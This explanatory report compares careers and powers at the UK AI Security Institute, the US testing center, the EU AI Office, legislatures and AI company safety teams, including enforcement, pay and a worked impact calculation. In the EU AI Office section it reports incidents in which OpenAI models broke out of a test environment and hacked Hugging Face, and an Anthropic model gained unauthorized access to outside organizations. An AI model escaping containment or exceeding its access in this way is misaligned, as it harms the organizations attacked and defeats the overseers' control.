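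The committee found ten gaps in British law and policy. The government has no statutory power to get access to a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment, and developers do not have to report incidents. The government has not defined which risks are acceptable, so even a regulator with the power to stop a release would have no standard for deciding when to do so. The committee also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and better controls on how companies use models internally before release. Internal use matters especially because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly long before the institute had a product to test.

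The MPs did not think one law could fix everything, so they proposed combining targeted legislation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Their plan is broader than ControlAI's, which centers on a regulator that would license frontier developers and prohibit certain capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission.

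Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so the formal response is due in mid-January 2027. Burnham's announcement on 30 November is the best early indication of what it will contain. He accepted the committee's aims on incident reporting and independent checks, but as principles for an international agreement. The one bill he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, does require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, and it sets tougher fines. But it applies to data centers, IT providers and essential services such as health and energy, so it is mainly aimed at organizations that might be attacked rather than companies whose models might help the attackers.

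The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system mostly by pointing to its results, telling Parliament in October that the institute was testing the latest models. His point is fair, since negotiation restored access in weeks, while a new law might have taken a year or more to secure it. But that access depended on the consent of a foreign government.

### Whether legal powers would work

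A British law could cover foreign AI developers by setting conditions for selling in Britain, as countries routinely do for other foreign products. This matters because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, American and Chinese firms make the majority of the most advanced models. Britain could require any company that offers a frontier model to British customers to let the institute test it first. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London.

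Such a law would still leave large gaps. It would give Britain little control over a model that an American company used only internally, or over Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A ban on British sales would not stop someone abroad from using a model to attack a British government department. If the US government told an American company not to show a model to foreign testers, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. British businesses would then lose a useful product, and the institute would still not see the model.

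The other main objection is that compulsion would damage cooperation. A law can require companies to provide a model, but it can't easily make them give the kind of help that OpenAI's staff gave the institute's testers in 2025. Companies worried about fines might send everything through their lawyers and volunteer nothing. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder, and the risk of losing cooperation is part of the difficulty.

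How much a law would reduce companies' cooperation depends on why they cooperate now. Companies that do it as a favor might stop, but those that do it because skilled outsiders find flaws for free would have a reason to continue under almost any legal system. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 tests suggest that the second motive is real, since both companies got fixes they valued. Parliament could also give the power to a separate regulator that would step in only after a company had refused a request, so the institute's scientists could work much as they do today. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the existing arrangement relies on the companies' goodwill and that this goodwill is no longer certain. If so, a law would put less cooperation at risk now than it would have in 2024.

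A duty to report incidents seems to have the strongest case. It would not require companies to hand over unreleased models, it would help the government even when an incident happened abroad, and a company that refused would have to explain itself afterwards. A power to halt deployment is harder to justify as a way to stop global risks, because it would mostly stop British customers from buying something everyone else could use. It might still be useful as leverage, especially if other countries adopted the same rule.

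### The US center and the White House

In Washington, the center has moved closer to the White House but lost much of its ability to advocate for itself. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from President Biden's White House after working there on the executive order that led to the institute's creation. Kelly left the institute in February 2025. Its last permanent director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST is filling in, so the center has no leader whose main job is to argue for it.

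Two former officials described to the Associated Press an informal reporting line to the White House. It could get a finding to the president's advisers within hours, but it also lets those advisers ask for changes without leaving much of a record.

The center still publishes some work, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped, so the important gap is in findings about American frontier models. Congress can help the staff by asking for work that the administration would rather keep private, as Senator Ted Budd did in June, but a senator's letter does not oblige anyone to publish. The House bill to write the center into law would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if its text required the center to publish.

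Executive Order 14409 shows that testing can become more important to a government without the center's staff gaining much say. The order assigned the classified cyber tests to the Treasury and two security agencies to build. The White House was still keeping the resulting framework private in September, a month after finishing it. Keeping some of it secret is sensible, because a detailed list of cyber tests could help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass. But a government can publish the rules of a process without publishing the tests. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell what result would count as dangerous, who would hear about it, or whether officials followed the advice they got.

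Some evidence suggests that closeness brought influence. During 2026 the administration signed testing agreements with three more companies, issued the order, and reportedly insisted that American agencies see new models before British ones. All of that made the staff's skills more valuable. But the models' growing cyber abilities would have pushed any government in this direction, and no public account identifies a White House decision that changed because of the center's advice. The loss of independence is better documented, with reports that officials have restricted what the staff publish and changed whom they report to. The staff may have persuaded the White House of important things in classified meetings, but nobody outside can verify it. A future administration could end the arrangement as informally as this one began it.

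The British institute's warning reached the public because the institute was close to the prime minister. In Washington, closeness to the White House has coincided with less publication. Burnham wanted people to read the letter, but a prime minister who found it inconvenient could have left it unpublished. The British staff had no stronger legal right to be heard than their American counterparts.

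## How an institute job compares with work at a regulator, a legislature or an AI company

The two institutes have no legal powers, so anyone who wants such powers behind their work has to work elsewhere. The closest equivalent among regulators is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Another option is to work for legislators, who can create such powers. Safety staff at an AI company can change a model without a law, but only if their managers agree.

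| Job | What staff see | What they decide | What they can say publicly | What could undo their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Unreleased models, if companies consent | What to test and what to recommend | Many findings in the UK; in the US, what the administration permits | A minister's or president's decision, or a company's withdrawal |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models that the law lets them demand | What to investigate and recommend; the Commission imposes the fines | Little during a case | A new EU law, or reluctance to use the powers |
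| Legislature | Mostly public evidence and what witnesses provide | Nothing directly; members vote | Little in their own names | An election, a lost vote or a later law |
| AI company | Models still in development | Tests and some fixes; executives decide on releases | What the employer approves | New management or a new strategy |

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk,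 restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it. A company can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for companies that refuse to hand over information, but the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the 3% maximum to them too.

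The EU amended the act just before enforcement began, in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept the August date for general-purpose models. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also gave the office supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to carry out on-site inspections and impose repeated penalties on companies that do not comply, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

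### How far the office has used them

By early December 2026 the office had demanded information but not announced an order or a fine. It prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's safety practices with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

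The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about how they handle large-scale risks.

The EU AI Office's first real test came from two incidents over the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and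 how companies monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

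This is more than the UK institute could have done. If a company gives the institute inadequate documents, its staff can only ask again, whereas a company that ignores the AI Office risks a fine. But the office acted after the harm had happened, and its authority over these incidents is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute this. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest before release, when the institutes do their most useful testing.

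The powers may still be used despite the slow start. Christoph compares them with those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Someone who joins the AI Office to work on an investigation should probably expect it to take years.

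The office is also short of people. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But a team of about 40 cannot test every frontier model as thoroughly as the UK institute's much larger technical staff test some of them. One capable analyst may therefore matter a great deal there, but would have less time for each model and less technical support.

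Political pressure could also weaken enforcement. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The announcement is at least some evidence that the Commission will act against a large American company. A prime minister can shrink the UK institute more easily than anyone can remove the AI Office's powers, but there is a danger that officials in Brussels won't use those powers.

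Outside experts can also work with the AI Office part-time, through its Scientific Panel. The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms and can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which can lead it to evaluate a model. They include Americans, Canadians and Britons, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Members sign confidentiality declarations, so they give up some freedom to speak in return for direct access to the regulator.

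### Working for legislators

Legislative staff can affect whether others get the power to test models or give orders to AI companies, though they have neither power themselves. In the UK Parliament, committee staff find witnesses, prepare questions and draft reports for MPs to amend and approve. The Commons committee that called in November for legal powers over frontier models relied on this kind of work. Without access to a model, its staff could still compare the government's promises with the institute's powers and show MPs the gaps.

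In Congress, aides draft bills, negotiate their wording and write many of the letters that members sign. An aide who improved the wording on publication in the House bill on the US center could do more for the center's independence than most of its staff could. But the bill still has to pass, and Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money the bill authorizes. If a bill has not passed when a Congress ends, it lapses and its supporters have to get it reintroduced.

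Any one aide's influence is hard to measure because bills and letters carry the names of members. The records of the House bill and of Senator Budd's letter to the center, for example, do not show who wrote which line. Aides can greatly influence a technical clause that few members have time to study. They can also spend years on a bill that never becomes law, as happened to anyone in Westminster who worked toward Labour's promised AI legislation.

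Some legislative jobs are openly partisan. *Expert on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advertised a post with the EPP Group, the largest political group in the European Parliament. The group's stated aims include fostering innovation and safeguarding citizens' rights, and someone in a job like this has to advance its position even where they would prefer stricter rules. Nonpartisan committee staff have more room to follow the evidence, but the committee's members still decide what to recommend.

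### Working on safety at an AI company

Company safety staff can study the technology most closely. They can test a model during training, compare it with versions the company never releases, and see how the company's researchers use it. This access matters most for models that a company uses internally to build their successors. If company staff find a flaw, they can report it directly to the engineers who can fix it.

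Companies have also cancelled or delayed models, and no institute is publicly known to have brought about either kind of decision. The clearest case is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI security* mentions another case, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that it was delaying its newest model. Safety staff may have persuaded their executives in both cases, but outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the decisions, because companies also worry about lawsuits, governments and their reputations.

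At an AI company, the people who decide whether to release a product have a strong interest in releasing it. Safety staff usually depend on the company for their pay and often own some of its shares, so they may lose money if they oppose a release. Their work can also make a risky product easier to sell. A large company can often replace a safety researcher with someone nearly as good, but if the researcher was unusually willing to disagree, the replacement may not be.

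Since August, European law has let people who work with AI developers report possible violations in confidence through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. An employee whose managers ignore a warning can therefore take it to a body with the power to demand documents. The tool does not entitle employees to publish what they know, and the office can only act on matters that the AI Act covers.

### Pay, contracts and nationality

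The UK AI Security Institute is open to the widest range of nationalities, at least for technical roles. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire almost any nationality for these roles and will sponsor visas. Non-technical applicants must meet civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status in the UK.

Security vetting can rule out some candidates. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Requirements vary by job, and one advertised role, for a senior software engineer on the institute's chemical and biological team, was open only to UK nationals who could get security clearance.

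That job offered £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. The institute pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. If two offers have the same total pay, the one with the larger allowance is therefore worth less. The careers page does not give a standard contract length, so applicants need to check each advert.

Candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* page listed six openings at the institute in June. In late November the institute listed no open technical roles, which will rule out a job there for many readers for now.

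The AI Office is more restrictive about nationality but plans to hire. In July the European Commission (2026) estimated that it would have about 40 openings in 2027 for contract staff to enforce the AI Act, including technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. A Commission notice from December 2024 required EU citizenship and offered a one-year contract that could be extended to six years in total. The Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) notice also gives six years as the usual maximum. Complex investigations can take years, so some staff may have to leave before their cases end.

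*The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2024 examples of monthly take-home pay for a specialist who moved to Brussels: about €4,180 with two years' experience, €4,670 with more than five years, and €6,170 with more than five years and two young children. These figures are after tax and the British ones are before tax, so they are not directly comparable. AI companies generally pay technical staff much more than either.

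### What career advisers and the institute say

The most enthusiastic claims about jobs at the AI Security Institute come from the institute itself. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) advert calls it "the best place to shape both AI development and government action". Its careers page promises "direct influence" over how governments and companies handle frontier AI, and quotes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as its former chief scientist and former research director. Recruitment pages select favourable quotes, so this is weak evidence about what the work achieves. The page also offers the chance to work with the prime minister's AI adviser, which was a stronger selling point when the adviser was also the institute's technology chief.

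80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, lists the institute's openings and links to an argument for taking technical expertise into AI policy. Listing the jobs doesn't mean it considers the institute better than a regulator or a company. Its AI security guide does recommend one kind of work, protecting AI systems from attackers, for people who suit it. The guide says that learning about AI is much easier than becoming skilled in security quickly, so an experienced security specialist may be unusually hard to replace, at an institute or anywhere else.

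The strongest argument against an institute job is that much of its value depends on access to models, which the employee cannot control. A tester may spend months building an evaluation and then find that a company, or the US government, will not provide the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 criticism is a reason to choose a regulator instead, at least for someone who mainly wants to stop dangerous releases.

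Joining the AI Office early may also bring more influence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If so, most people hired in 2027 will arrive too late, because even the six-month period ends in early February. They could still influence how the office handles its first major cases.

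### Technical, policy and leadership posts

At an institute, technical staff have the most direct effect on what companies fix, because they choose how to attack a model and can show engineers exactly what failed. Their influence depends on skill and access, and doesn't require meeting ministers.

Policy staff work on how findings are used. They might turn a test result into a warning to hospitals, or explain to officials why a proposed law would miss models that companies use only internally. This work can affect many more people than one product fix, but its effects are harder to trace and ministers can ignore it more easily. Policy staff who cannot judge the technical evidence risk repeating whatever a company tells them.

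A few leaders have another kind of influence. The UK institute's two directors wrote directly to Burnham, and senior staff can negotiate with companies and decide what the institute studies. If a director persuades a company to restore access, every tester benefits. Someone taking a junior post would not have that influence themselves, although a junior tester may produce the result that the director's argument depends on.

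At the AI Office, a technical specialist might find that a model breaches the rules, and a lawyer might determine whether the finding survives an appeal. Because the office has legal powers, legal skill can matter there as much as technical skill. At an institute that cannot issue orders, a lawyer has fewer ways to change what a company does.

### A worked comparison

A rough calculation can help someone compare two offers. Yearly impact is the number of findings per year, times the share that somebody acts on, times the share that others would have missed, times the person's edge over the next candidate. An edge of 0.2, a number invented for illustration, means that the next candidate would achieve 80% as much in the same job.

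| | Institute tester | Regulator's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Findings a year | 10 | 2 |
| Share acted on | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share others would have missed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Edge over the next candidate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yearly impact | 0.36 | 0.216 |

The tester scores higher because they find more problems, even though companies act on a smaller share of them. A score of 0.36 means about one additional useful finding every three years. This is low for a full-time job because most of what the tester finds would have come to light anyway or been found by the runner-up for the job.

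If the tester loses model access for half the year and finds nothing during that time, the tester's score falls to 0.18, below the analyst's. The two jobs score the same if the tester has access for 60% of the year. A 32-day gap, the shortest that fits the public record of Anthropic's absence in 2026, would reduce the tester's score only to about 0.33, even if every company had withdrawn at once. On these numbers, one dispute of that length is not a good reason to turn down the institute job, but repeated or much longer disputes would be.

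The person's edge matters just as much. A security specialist with an edge of 0.4 would score 0.72, double the tester's score. The analyst would match the original tester with an edge of one third, which is plausible for an EU citizen with rare technical skills because the AI Office cannot hire from the whole world. Applicants can rarely know their edge in advance, but they can ask how long a post has been vacant and how many strong candidates the employer usually gets.

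The calculation treats all findings as equally important. If the analyst's findings mattered 1.7 times as much on average, the analyst would come out slightly ahead. One finding that led a regulator to withdraw a dangerous model, or one institute test that uncovered a catastrophic flaw, could outweigh years of small fixes. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Companies may behave better because a regulator could fine them, even in a year when its analysts find nothing.

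The score also leaves out advice to ministers. The tests behind the UK directors' November letter would add nothing to it unless a company fixed something, even if they helped to persuade a prime minister to make AI safety a priority. This omission makes the calculation of little use for policy staff and directors.

Staff move between these employers and take their knowledge with them. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the UK institute, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, went on to work at Anthropic. The AI Office recruited its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, from Oxford. A few years of testing frontier models could make someone a much better regulator or legislative adviser, even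 if few of their own findings led to a fix. However, officials who hope to work for an AI company later may be reluctant to criticize it now.
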